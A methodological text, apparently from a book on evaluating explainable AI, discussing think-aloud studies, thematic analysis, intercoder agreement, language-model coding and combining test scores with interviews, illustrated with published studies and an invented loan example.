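Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) used more neutral prompts in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*. Ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid looked at a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return after treatment. The system explained each prediction by showing a few earlier patients who had influenced it.

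The oncologists first did two practice tasks, one of which was to voice the thoughts they'd had when choosing their shoes that morning. The researchers wanted statements like "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes", and told participants not to say that they had chosen brown shoes because rain wouldn't leave marks on them, since that analyses the thought instead of voicing it. This feedback is a good idea, but the task is a poor warm-up because people had to remember a decision from hours before, whereas mental multiplication gives them something to think about as they speak.

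Participants then saw a patient's relapse score on its own, and the researcher asked, "Can you tell me what you are thinking?" The researcher added the explanation and asked again, then showed a second, more complex case. If participants fell silent, the researcher reminded them to keep talking. The whole session took 13 to 18 minutes.

Only three of the ten understood how the explanation worked. Some thought the system had calculated the score from the two or three patients on the screen, although it had learned from more than 1,000. One asked whether the system had compared the patient with "the 2 other patients here or a bigger group". The developers had not planned a test question about this. They concluded that the display needed to show how many patients the system had learned from and how accurate it was.

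Anjara and colleagues say the sessions produced more useful information than several months of gathering requirements from clinicians. If so, thinking aloud may not be the reason. The earlier discussions involved only two oncologists and took place before there was a prototype, and people find it easier to criticise something they can see. An ordinary interview about the same screens might have worked as well.

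The oncologists also had no decision to make, so much of what they said was a review of the display for the researcher, with remarks such as "This is more useful for research", rather than thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense. Such remarks are good evidence of what they found confusing or unhelpful, but weaker evidence of how they would use the score when treating a patient. Asking them to choose a follow-up schedule for each patient would have given them a decision to think through. Most of them also spoke in English, which was not their main working language, and this may have affected the results.

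### Test first or talk first

After the open comments, Anjara and colleagues asked five questions with two possible answers each, including whether the system was confusing, overwhelming or misleading. This order was sensible because if the researchers had already used the word "confusing", the oncologists might have repeated it in their comments on the display.

A knowledge test can influence people in the same way. Suppose the loan applicant is asked whether income is the most important factor for everyone, and one of the answer options is "You can't tell from this chart." In a later interview, she says that the chart covers only her own case. She may have known this all along, or the question may have given her the idea.

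An interview can also influence the next task. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists each assessed three cancer cases and were interviewed after every case. The explanations went from the least to the most interpretable, so that nobody could apply what they learned from a fuller explanation to a simpler one. This order is a good precaution, but any improvement on the third case could come from the explanation, practice or the earlier interviews.

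Talking before a test can raise people's scores, especially if they have to explain the material. In a large meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues, prompting students to explain material to themselves, usually in writing, improved learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, according to The Psychologist. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) gives the effect as 0.68 for prompts to explain something, 0.42 for prompts to justify it and 0.19 for metacognitive prompts, though the last figure comes from only three studies.

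On a test where scores have a standard deviation of two questions, an effect of 0.55 amounts to about one extra correct answer. That is close to the 1.22-question difference between the two tools in the PatchLens study. The average effect of plain thinking aloud in the meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues would amount to roughly a tenth of a question. Researchers can therefore let people think aloud before a test with little risk, but should wait until afterwards to ask for reasons.

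For the loan study, a workable one-hour session would run as follows:

1. The researcher gives the instruction and warm-up tasks (10 minutes).
2. Participants study the explanation and predict decisions for new applicants while thinking aloud. The researcher says nothing except "Keep talking" (15 minutes).
3. Participants rate their own understanding, then take the knowledge test in silence and give their confidence after each answer (15 minutes).
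4. They explain in their own words how the system decides, and give their reasons for a few right and wrong answers (10 minutes).
5. The researcher interviews them about their feelings and whether they think the system is fair (10 minutes).

With 20 participants, this means 20 hours of sessions and nearly 12 hours of recorded speech. If correcting an automatic transcript takes two hours for every hour of speech, the researcher will have spent about 43 hours before coding anything.

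The main drawback of this order is that the test may influence the explanations participants give in step 4. If those explanations matter more than the scores, participants should give them before the test. The scores will then come from people who have practised explaining the system, which most real applicants won't have done. Using the same order in every group doesn't fully solve this when the study compares two types of AI explanation. Having to explain the system might help people most when the AI explanation they saw was unclear, which would make the worse type look better than it is.

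A researcher could measure the effect by giving the test to a second group who didn't have to explain anything. But the study would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. A study with 20 interviews is too small for this, so its report should state the order of the tasks and the exact wording of every prompt.

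## Turning transcripts into themes

The 20 sessions of the loan study would produce nearly 12 hours of speech, or up to 100,000 words. *Thematic analysis* is a common way to make sense of that much text. Researchers label passages with codes, then group the codes into themes that answer the research question. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out the best-known version in *Using Thematic Analysis in Psychology* (2006). It has six phases: getting to know the data, coding, generating themes, reviewing them, defining them and writing up. Researchers often return to an earlier phase when they find a problem in a later one.

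### From a passage to a theme

Suppose the refused loan applicant, looking at her chart, says this (the passage is invented):

> "So income's minus eighteen, that's the big one. Which I sort of knew. But payment history's only plus four, and I've never missed a payment in my life, so... not much of a thank-you, is it? I don't know. Maybe I'm reading it wrong. They've got all the figures and I've got a bar."

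In the first phase, the researcher reads the whole transcript while listening to the recording. The applicant might sound amused at "thank-you" and defeated by the end, which the words alone don't show. In the second, the researcher codes the passage.

| Her words | Code |
|---|---|
| "income's minus eighteen, that's the big one" | Takes the longest bar as the main reason |
| "Which I sort of knew" | Chart confirms what she expected |
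| "not much of a thank-you, is it?" | Good conduct deserves more credit |
| "Maybe I'm reading it wrong" | Doubts her own reading |
| "They've got all the figures and I've got a bar" | Bank knows more than she does |

A useful code makes sense without the passage beside it. "Payment history" would be too vague, because it could cover praise, complaint or confusion.

These codes stay close to what she said, but a researcher can also code what she assumes. She treats the +4 as a reward for paying on time, but the chart compares her with the average applicant. If most applicants also pay on time, her record will contribute little. The researcher might add the code "reads a contribution as a reward", though another researcher could dispute that interpretation.

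In the third phase, the researcher looks for codes that belong together. For example, another participant might say "I suppose the computer's got its reasons" and a third might say "I was never any good at graphs." Together with the last two codes in the table, these remarks suggest a possible theme, that people doubt themselves when the chart seems wrong. "Reactions to the chart" would not be a theme in Braun and Clarke's sense, because it names a topic without making a point about it.

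In the fourth phase, the researcher checks the theme against the rest of the data. For example, two participants who work in accounting might have said immediately that the chart must be wrong. The researcher could limit the theme to people without a financial background, but two people are weak evidence for doing so, and it may be better to keep the theme and report the exceptions. In the fifth phase, the researcher writes a short definition of the theme that also states what it excludes, such as people who doubted the chart because they had misread it. In the sixth phase, the researcher writes the report, including enough quotations for readers to judge the theme themselves.

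### Where the codes come from

The codes in the table came from the applicant's words. A researcher can instead start with codes from an existing framework, such as the six facets of understanding. Under that framework, "that's the big one" would count as explaining and "Maybe I'm reading it wrong" as self-reflection, but the complaint about the thank-you doesn't obviously fit any facet. Ready-made codes save time and make studies easier to compare, but researchers who use only these codes are likely to miss what the framework doesn't cover.

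Many studies use both codes chosen in advance and codes drawn from the transcripts. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 15 cardiovascular professionals about three types of explanation. The researchers took their framework codes from a scale for rating satisfaction with explanations and added others that arose from the interviews.

Researchers also decide how fixed the codes should be. In *reflexive* thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke favour, codes change as the researcher's understanding grows. One person often does all the coding and explains how their background shaped it. For example, a former loan officer might hear the thank-you remark as naive, while someone who has been refused credit might hear it as a fair complaint.

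In *codebook* analysis, researchers write down each code with a definition, so that several people can apply it in roughly the same way. An entry for the loan study might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Code | Doubts own reading |
| Definition | Participant suggests that they may have misunderstood the explanation |
| Use for | "Maybe I'm reading it wrong", "I'm probably missing something" |
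| Don't use for | "This chart is confusing" (code as "finds chart unclear") |
| Borderline case | "I don't know" on its own: code only if it refers to the chart |

The last two rows are the most useful, because coders rarely disagree about obvious cases. A codebook is suited to reporting how many applicants misread the chart, while reflexive analysis is better for studying how people come to accept or resent a refusal.

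### Thirty-nine people and a mushroom classifier

*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024), a study at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, applied thematic analysis to interviews with an unusually varied group of 13 fungi experts, 8 computing students and 18 students of social sciences and humanities. Most of the experts held an official certificate in identifying fungi. Anyone planning a similar study can examine the transcripts, codebook and code counts in the public dataset *XAI-FUNGI*, although the transcripts are in Polish.

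The AI system classified mushrooms as edible or not, and was 99.97% accurate on test data. Participants went through 14 slides about it. Some summarised the data, and others showed SHAP and LIME charts, a counterfactual, and rules made by a method called Anchor. An Anchor rule lists conditions under which the AI nearly always gives the same answer. For example, one slide gave conditions under which the AI would call a mushroom edible with 97.2% certainty.

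*Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the design more fully. Participants thought aloud while answering 17 questions, each tied to a type of explanation. The students then classified three mushrooms as edible or inedible (two were edible) and said how certain they were. They also rearranged the slides into the order they found most useful. The experts did neither task. The classification test was so short that a student who guessed every answer had a one in eight chance of getting them all right.

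Comments coded under "LIME" also need careful interpretation because they are about a custom chart. LIME normally explains one output at a time, but for the LIME slide the researchers averaged its results over many mushrooms and dropped features with little average effect.

In the study by Bobek and colleagues, two researchers independently generated codes from the material. Three coders then worked together, agreeing on changes to the codebook as they went. The codes covered trust, difficulties, the appearance of the slides, feelings such as interest and uncertainty, and knowledge of fungi, charts or human behaviour. The team compared how often the codes came up in each group.

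| Group | Codes that came up more often |
|---|---|
| Computing students, compared with other students | Comprehensibility, unreadability, difficulties, trust, interest, confusion, feeling overwhelmed |
| Social science and humanities students, compared with computing students | Colours and appearance, credibility, uselessness, knowledge of fungi, uncertainty, tiredness, nervousness |
| Experts, compared with both student groups | Feeling overwhelmed (all 13), methods of analysis (all 13), expectations (12 of 13) |

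"Methods of analysis" refers to how participants went about judging a mushroom. All 13 experts said that a fungus's toxicity depends on its species, and 10 guessed at how the AI had identified species or how it could do better with fuller data.

Several features of the study make the comparison less clear than it looks in the table. The researchers added some codes for the experts only, including the one for species, so students could not have received them whatever they said. The researchers also coded 26 sets of notes that facilitators wrote after sessions, and a code applied to those notes records a facilitator's impression. With dozens of codes and only eight computing students, some differences between the student groups would arise by chance.

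Teachers also interviewed students at their own university. Some students said they would trust the AI over their own knowledge of mushrooms, and some assumed that competent experts had helped compile the data. Bobek and colleagues warn that the relationship between teacher and student may have biased such answers. It may also have affected students' feelings, since a student coded as nervous could have been nervous about the chart or about being questioned by a lecturer. The experts had no such relationship with their interviewers, and they took part by video call instead of in a university office, so they differed from the students in more than expertise.

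### Experts who talked about fungi instead

Sometimes an expert talked about the biology of fungi instead of interpreting the slide. The researchers coded this as "omission" and identified two reasons for it. Some experts could not read the chart and turned to a subject they knew well. Others refused to interpret it, arguing that the data shown were useless for identifying a species and so for deciding whether a mushroom was poisonous.

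On a written test, both kinds of expert might have left the answer blank and scored zero. A developer reading those scores would probably simplify the chart, which could help the first kind of expert but not the second, who objected to the data.

The objection deserved an answer because of how the dataset was made. It has 61,069 specimens from 173 species, but many are artificial, generated from a smaller set of real observations. It also labels specimens of unknown edibility as poisonous. The model's 99.97% accuracy on such data does not show that it would be safe to use in a forest. An expert who rejected the chart may have understood the system's limits better than a student who read every bar correctly.

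The second reason is better supported than the first because experts stated it themselves, whereas the first depends on the researchers' judgement that someone was covering for a difficulty. However, an expert who can't read a chart may also find it easier to call the chart worthless. An interviewer could separate the cases by asking a simple factual question, such as which feature has the longest bar, before returning to the objection. Someone who answers easily and still rejects the chart is not hiding a reading problem.

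Bobek and colleagues conclude more broadly from the interviews that students got stuck on the charts without connecting them to real mushrooms. Experts, they say, used the charts to judge the data and didn't even try to understand how the AI had reached its results. The claim that experts didn't try seems too strong. Ten experts offered ideas about how the AI identified species or could do so better, and at least the first kind of idea is an attempt to understand it. The count doesn't show how many experts made that attempt, because the study used one code for both kinds of idea instead of two.

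Neither paper compares the students' mushroom classifications with the codes from their interviews. This comparison is possible because each participant has the same identifier throughout the files. A researcher could check, for example, whether students who were certain but wrong talked about the charts differently from those who were certain and right. With 26 students and three questions each, the comparison would be more useful for choosing which transcripts to read closely than as a statistical test.

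### What code counts measure

The table of group differences does not reliably show how strongly each group felt, such as whether the computing students were more confused or the experts the most overwhelmed. Bobek and colleagues come close to reading it this way when they treat the occurrence of a code as a sign of how much a topic preoccupied someone, but participants' answers to a short questionnaire conflict with that reading. All 13 experts received the code for feeling overwhelmed, yet they rated the explanations as fairly understandable and moderately difficult. Computing students received more codes for difficulties than the other students, yet rated the explanations as more understandable than the others did.

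These results don't have to conflict. A participant could count as overwhelmed after a single remark about one crowded slide, while the questionnaire asked about the whole set. Computing students may have named specific problems because they understood the charts well enough to find them. Their remarks also received more codes for both comprehensibility and unreadability, which makes sense if the "comprehensibility" code covers any comment, positive or negative, on how clear a chart is.

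Counts also depend on how much people talk. Suppose one participant mentions confusion 10 times in 5,000 words and another mentions it 6 times in 2,000. The second has the lower count but the higher rate, at 3 mentions per 1,000 words against 2. Neither the count nor the rate measures how strongly people feel. Somebody who says once that they would never let this system near a patient may feel far more strongly than somebody who mutters "confusing" at every slide. The interviewer's questions also affect counts. Every expert said that toxicity depends on species, but the interviewers had asked all of them how to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

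Reporting the number of people beside the number of mentions lets readers tell whether 15 mentions came from 15 people or from three who raised the point repeatedly. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* does this for every code. Its positive and negative counts don't always add up to the 15 participants, because the researchers did not assign a position to people who took no clear one. Researchers who want to know how strongly people feel should ask everyone the same question with a rating scale, and use the transcripts to find out what the feeling is about.

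### Cohen's kappa

If a study does report how many people said something, readers need to know whether another coder would have reached a similar number. The simplest check is the percentage of passages on which two coders agree. Its weakness is that coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one code is much more common than the others. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

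Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each code. The fraction divides the amount by which the coders' agreement exceeded chance by the most it could have exceeded chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

In the curve study by Baer and colleagues, the two coders agreed on 173 of 200 descriptions, or 86.5%, with κ = .745. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

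p_e = (p_o − κ)/(1 − κ) = (0.865 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.47

So the coders would have agreed on nearly half of the descriptions by chance, mostly because the "wrong rule" category is so large. In the final codes, 126 of the 200 descriptions named a wrong rule, 37 named the right one and 37 named none. Two coders who assigned codes at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.63² + 0.185² + 0.185², which is also about 0.47. The coders' actual agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

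Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare codes. If two coders each find five cases of "omission" in 100 passages but have only two in common, they agree on 94 passages (the two shared cases and the 92 that neither marked). Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ is only (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ .37. An average across all codes could hide this low value, so a study should report kappa separately for each code that supports an important claim.

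Kappa values from .61 to .80 are commonly called "substantial", but the boundaries are arbitrary. Standard kappa also counts a near miss as a full disagreement. The FairAware study used a weighted version, which suits marks because a disagreement of half a point is less serious than one of two points. Cohen's kappa works for two coders, so a team of three would need a related statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha.

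All these statistics assume that the coders are judging the same units. The curve study easily met this assumption because it had one short description per person. In an interview, one coder may mark a sentence and another the whole paragraph around it. Researchers usually solve this by first dividing the transcripts into fixed segments, such as one per answer, for both coders to use.

Two coders can agree closely and still be wrong. If both apply a generous definition, like the one in the curve study, they may give credit to participants who only half understood.

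### Whether reflexive analysis needs agreement

Braun and Clarke object to using agreement statistics in reflexive analysis. In their view, a code is a researcher's interpretation, and a transcript contains no correct set of codes for two people to discover. If the former loan officer and the refused borrower code the thank-you remark differently, each may have noticed something real. High agreement might only show that someone trained both coders to see the same things. Seeking agreement can also favour shallow codes, because two people agree more easily on "mentions payment history" than on "reads a contribution as a reward".

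Other qualitative researchers find the check useful even if there is no single correct answer. Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe, in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), argue that it can make coding more systematic and transparent and prompt discussion within a team. On this view, the check is useful partly because it reveals disagreements. If one coder marks "I don't know" as self-doubt and the other doesn't, they have found a gap in the definition of self-doubt.

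Much of the dispute goes away once researchers are clear about what they are claiming. A count such as "Fourteen of 20 applicants misread the chart" is worth little if a second coder would have found eight. Kappa would do little, however, to support an interpretation such as "Applicants treat the chart as a verdict on their character." Readers can judge that better from long quotations, the cases that don't fit, and an account of how the researcher arrived at it.

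Problems arise when a study borrows from both traditions. Bobek and colleagues describe their analysis as reflexive and cite Braun and Clarke, but they also used a shared codebook and compared how often codes occurred in each group. Such comparisons depend on coders treating every group alike, yet they report no agreement statistic. Omitting one would be acceptable in a reflexive study, and coordination among the three coders probably removed many inconsistencies. The coders almost certainly recognized which transcripts came from fungi experts, but they could have coded a sample of the student transcripts independently, without knowing the students' subjects, and reported how well they agreed.

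### Coding with language models

Language models can now label, or code, a long transcript in minutes, but their value depends on how much checking the codes need. In an interview published by Becaris Publishing, a researcher describes her or his team's pilot of the AI coding feature in Atlas.ti, a program for analysing qualitative data. Many of the codes were incorrect, and checking them felt even more repetitive than ordinary coding. The researcher suspected that coding by hand would have been quicker and more meaningful. The tool was more promising for suggesting codes from participants' own language, which was useful because the team normally starts from a fixed list.

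This is one team's impression of one tool, without error rates, and it may not hold for newer language models, which have improved quickly. But a researcher still has to read the passage to know whether a code is wrong, and that work is easy to overlook.

Braun and Clarke object on principle to using generative AI for reflexive analysis. A 2025 open letter they co-wrote, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, argues that such models cannot make meaning and that this kind of analysis should remain a human practice. The objection would still hold if the models improved, because the purpose of reflexive analysis is for a particular person to think through the material. It is much weaker for a codebook study in which the model is used to find every passage where someone doubts their own reading.

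A researcher can test a language model that codes transcripts as they would test a new assistant. People first code a few transcripts and settle the codebook. The model then codes the same transcripts without seeing the human codes, and the researcher compares the two sets code by code, paying particular attention to rare codes. A program should confirm that every quotation the model returns appears word for word in the transcript. Running the model twice shows whether its codes are stable, but both runs can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is not evidence that the codes are right.

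"Omission" would be a hard test case. An expert's speech about gills and spores looks like an ordinary answer unless the coder knows which slide was on the screen and what the question was. The transcripts in *XAI-FUNGI* carry tags for the slide and question, which a model would need. The dataset is less useful for checking the result, because its code summary gives only how often each code occurred per participant and type of explanation, not the passages themselves. A model could match the human counts while coding entirely different passages. A team that plans to publish its data can avoid this by releasing the coded passages with the counts, if participants have agreed. Participants also need to know beforehand if an outside company's model will process what they say.

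## Combining test scores with verbal reports

Many studies collect both test scores and transcripts but report them in separate chapters and never compare them. *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain, Murphy and Nicholl, 2010) describes this as a common problem in health research and argues that readers then learn no more than they would from two unrelated studies. Researchers need to plan the comparison, because "triangulation" can refer to two different aims.

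### Confirming a finding or adding to it

One aim of combining test scores with verbal reports is to confirm a finding by two methods. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that agreement between two methods is better evidence that both measure what they are meant to when the methods differ as much as possible. Agreement between two very similar tests shows only that a result is repeatable, because every score reflects the method as well as the thing measured. For example, a multiple-choice score on the loan system partly reflects skill at multiple-choice tests, and a coder's judgement of an interview partly reflects how easily the person talks.

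Campbell and Fiske illustrated the danger with a study that measured 57 people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers by both interview and checklist. In the interviews, attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, but attitudes to bosses in the interviews correlated at −0.10 with attitudes to bosses on the checklist. They saw no evidence of a general attitude to authority in these results, though the interviews alone would seem to show one.

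An XAI researcher can run the same check by using both a questionnaire and an interview to measure two things, such as understanding of the loan system and trust in the bank. If coders' ratings of understanding in the interviews correlate more closely with their ratings of trust than with the questionnaire scores for understanding, the coders may be giving higher understanding ratings to people who sound positive.

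The other aim is to cover parts of understanding that a single method misses. Denzin (2015), a sociologist who helped to popularise triangulation, calls combining methods "an alternative to validation" in his encyclopedia entry *Triangulation*, and expects different methods to give different pictures. He also uses the term for combining data sources, investigators or theories, so two coders reading the same transcript would count as triangulation too. In *Triangulation and Integration*, Moran-Ellis, Alexander and colleagues (2006) trace how researchers moved from seeking confirmation towards seeking coverage, often without saying which they meant.

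The loan study could have both aims. A test question and an applicant's explanation can both show whether she knows that the chart covers only her case, so one can confirm the other. But if she says in the interview that she finds the rule insulting, a knowledge test could not confirm or refute that.

### Which method comes first

If a study collects scores and verbal reports in the same period, researchers can use findings from one to guide further analysis of the other. O'Cathain and colleagues describe a study of when people seek medical help, which combined 22 interviews with a survey of 911 people. Interviewees talked about not wasting scarce health care. The researchers therefore expected that survey respondents who thought people used services inappropriately would seek help less often, but these respondents were just as likely to seek it as other respondents. When the researchers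 reread the transcripts, they noticed that interviewees had criticised other people's use of services, not their own, and considered anxiety a good reason to see a doctor. The researchers then confirmed in the survey data that anxiety about symptoms predicted seeking help.

Testing first lets a researcher choose whom to interview, such as people who were confident but wrong. This works best if the interviewer shows people their own answers, since they may have forgotten their reasoning. Luck alone will probably cause some disagreement between the test and the interview. People chosen for very low scores were probably a little unlucky on the test, so on average they will seem to understand more in the interview, even if both methods are sound.

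Interviewing first helps the researcher write a test about misunderstandings that people actually have. One study of a heart treatment service began with 16 interviews, used them to write a questionnaire for 595 patients and 418 carers, and then interviewed 17 of the patients who were dissatisfied with their aftercare. The main weakness of this order is that the questionnaire may leave out anything the few people interviewed first didn't mention. Two XAI studies from 2026 show both the benefit and the weakness.

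### CoAX: strategies from 20 students, tested on 335 people

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud during forward simulation. The students predicted, for example, whether an AI would label a wine as high or low quality, based on five attributes such as alcohol content and acidity. After each prediction, they saw the AI's answer. Each student worked with two of three conditions: no explanation, an importance chart or a feature attribution. The importance chart showed only how strongly each attribute supported the AI's prediction, while the feature attribution also showed influences against it.

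Two researchers coded the transcripts, and a third reviewed the result. They found four strategies.

| Strategy | What the student did |
|---|---|
| Sensitive features | Decided which attributes generally matter and ignored the rest |
| Salient features | Looked at the longest bars for this wine and recalled wines with similar values |
| Attribution sum | Added up the influences for and against each label |
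| Importance categorisation | Looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's actual values |

A prediction score would not have revealed the last strategy. One student, for example, chose one label when the bar for "Vinegar Taint" was longer than the bar for alcohol, and the other label otherwise. This strategy is unreliable because an attribute can be important for either label, depending on its value.

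The researchers then turned each strategy into a computer model. Most of the models store past examples and give a new case the label of the most similar ones. Older examples count less in the models, so one that is four times as old counts half as much. The attribution-sum model adds up the influences and turns the total into a probability.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested the models with 335 people recruited online, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension check. Each person saw one type of explanation or none, for one of three AI systems. They completed two rounds, each with 10 practice predictions and 36 test predictions. People who had practised with an explanation also saw it during half of the test predictions.

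| Explanation in practice | On screen in the test? | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Yes | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance | Yes | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Attribution | No | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance | No | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| None | No | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

In the forest results, people who had practised with attributions got 94.7% right with the chart on screen but only 56.6% without it, about the same as people who had never seen an explanation. They had learned to read the chart, but apparently little about the AI. Adding up the chart's bars nearly gives away the answer. The paper says that practising with explanations significantly improved later predictions without them, but its detailed results support this in only one of the six comparisons (importance charts for wine).

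The online participants never described their reasoning, so the researchers checked which strategy's model best matched each person's answers. When an importance chart was on screen, the attribution sum strategy best matched 37–39% of sessions, and the sensitive features strategy, which ignores the chart, best matched 22–35%. 14.2% of participants were best described as guessing.

The attribution sum strategy was also associated with the highest accuracy, but that result is partly circular. The strategy tends to produce the AI's answers, so people who often gave those answers were likely to be labelled as using it, whatever they were thinking.

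The CoAX models' fit is also less clear than the paper suggests. With attributions, they gave an average probability of about 73% to the answers people chose, compared with 65% for a small neural network (both are geometric averages calculated from the paper's measure of fit). But the neural network did better on a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable settings, scoring 21.3 against 25.7 (lower is better). The paper's table still highlights CoAX as the best fit for attributions. With importance charts or no explanation, CoAX did slightly better on both measures.

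Bin Rawshan and colleagues only modelled strategies that the 20 students had voiced, so they could not have detected any other strategy among the 335 people in the larger study. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete and name one plausible strategy that they never observed. They considered it infeasible to question people during all 92 predictions. But they could have asked everyone to describe their method once, after the last prediction, and compared the answers with the fitted strategies.

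### Explanation Navigator: misreadings turned into a test

Xuan and colleagues used their nine interviews about credit decisions to find out how people misread explanations, and then measured how common the misreadings were among 316 people online. For example, all nine interviewees misread individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if a feature varied, as showing how important that feature was.

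In the interviews, the researchers also tried to correct misreadings by showing people all three types of explanation together, then letting them question a chatbot that replied with whichever explanation contained the answer. Many misreadings persisted after both steps. One participant, after reading the explanation that did show importance, still said, "I would rather use ICE to find the information." The researchers concluded that people also need to be told why their original reading was wrong, and built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator to do this.

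In the online experiment, people saw either a feature attribution or ICE curves. One group had only a brief note about the explanation. A second used a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and a third used the full Navigator, which also provided an explanation that could. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table shows how often people chose it.

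| Help received | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

On the four questions that the explanation did answer, people who had used the Navigator did better than people with only the note, by 12.8 points for feature attributions and 13.4 points for ICE curves. If they had achieved the earlier result simply by choosing "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on these four questions.

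In both the interviews and the experiment, people read more into explanations than they contained. But the two findings are not independent. The test covered much the same things as the interviews, and the researchers had given the chatbot a list of the misreadings they heard in the interviews, so it taught people about the kinds of mistake that the test measured. The researchers also didn't ask participants in the experiment for their reasons, so the results show how often participants drew unsupported conclusions but not whether they did so for the same reasons as the interviewees.

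The researchers also relied on the interviews when they decided not to test a chatbot that supplies the right explanation without mentioning the limits of the first one. The interviews had suggested that this doesn't work. That evidence comes from nine people who had already defended their readings aloud to a researcher, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. The experiment shows that the full Navigator works better than explaining limits alone, but not whether supplying the right explanation alone would have been enough.

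### Four participants side by side

Neither of the larger samples includes both a test score and a verbal report from the same person. When a study has both, O'Cathain and colleagues recommend a table with one row per person and a column for each kind of data.

Hypothetical participants in the loan study predict the decision for 12 new applicants. The system refuses people who have both an income below £45,000 and debts above £10,000. Five of the applicants meet both conditions, five meet neither, one has only a low income and one has only large debts. A score of 10 or more counts as high, since someone guessing has about a 2% chance of reaching it.

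| Participant | Score | Stated rule | Average confidence | Feeling voiced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 11 | "Low income and big debts together" | 85% | Anger: "So a nurse with a car loan gets nothing?" |
| Dev | 11 | "Anyone on a low income" | 90% | Relief: "Oh good, that's simple" |
| Esther | 6 | "Low income and big debts together" | 50% | Frustration: "I keep losing track" |
| Farid | 5 | "They go by your age" | 90% | Boredom: "Are there many more?" |

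Carla's score and account both suggest that she knows the rule. Her anger is about the rule itself, so a simpler explanation would not help her. The researcher should still check which applicant she got wrong. If it was the one with a low income and small debts, she may have been judging mainly by income despite what she said.

Dev could have got his high score by following the wrong rule he described, because refusing everyone with a low income gives exactly 11 right answers. If his one mistake was the applicant with a low income and small debts, he was probably following that rule, and the test needs more applicants like that one. If he got that applicant right, he may know more than he managed to say. The researcher could then show him two applicants with the same low income but different debts and ask what the system would do.

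Esther can state the rule, but she scored no better than guessing. She may have repeated the explanation without understanding it, or she may understand it but mix up the figures under pressure. Her frustration fits either possibility. Her confidence matches her score, so she seems to realise that she is struggling. Asking her to work through two of the applicants aloud, with no time limit, would help show which problem she has.

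Farid's score and account both show that he has not understood, and his confidence shows that he doesn't realize it, but none of this shows why. He may have been too bored to read the explanation, or he may have relied on a belief he already had about banks. The researcher should ask where the idea about age came from and check whether other participants mentioned it. If several did, something in the explanation may have suggested it.

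A full report would also give the number of people in each of the four combinations. In the curve study by Baer and colleagues, for example, people like Dev made up nearly half of those who predicted well from fully correct explanations.

The table also helps find people who don't fit a general claim. O'Cathain and colleagues made one with 21 health studies as rows, ordered by how well each had combined its methods. Researchers they interviewed had said that a study needs an experienced qualitative researcher to get its interviews published. Two rows showed that having such a researcher was neither necessary nor enough.

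### Agreement, partial agreement, silence and contradiction

The table compares data about individuals, but a study also has to compare its overall findings. O'Cathain and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers list the findings from each method on one page and sort them into four categories. These are agreement, partial agreement, silence (only one method produced the finding) and dissonance, or contradiction. The loan study might produce this list, again with invented results from 20 people:

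| Topic | Knowledge test | Verbal reports | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income hurt the applicant's score most | 18 people right | 17 say so | Agreement |
| The chart covers one applicant | 15 right | 14 say so, but 6 of them later apply it to others | Partial agreement |
| The rule is unfair | No question | 12 say so | Silence |
| Paying off debt could lead to approval | 16 right | 13 say that only a higher income would help | Contradiction |

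The test scores don't cover fairness because the test had no questions about it. Topics missing from the transcripts need more careful interpretation. The mushroom experts who talked about fungi instead of the chart gave no evidence of how well they could read it, so the researcher should not count them as having failed.

Contradictions between test answers and interviews deserve the most attention. If people picked "pay off debt" on the test but didn't mention it in the interview, they may have picked it because it sounded sensible. Or the interviewer may have asked what would help most, so they left out smaller changes. The researcher can check the wording of both questions before deciding that people are confused.

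Partial agreement can also change what a finding means. In the study of the heart treatment service, carers of patients using the new service were more likely to rate hospital visits as inconvenient than carers of patients receiving usual care. The interviews supported this finding but showed that the inconvenience mattered little to carers, because the treatment had saved their relative's life.

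### When two methods share a mistake

Moran-Ellis and colleagues note that advocates of triangulation have tended to overlook the possibility that two methods with similar flaws may hide an error instead of exposing it. Suppose a test and an interview each misclassify one in five people who don't understand as understanding. If the errors are independent, both methods will misclassify only one in 25 of these people. If the errors have the same cause, such as accepting phrases copied from the explanation, both could misclassify as many as one in five, and the researcher would be more confident without being more accurate.

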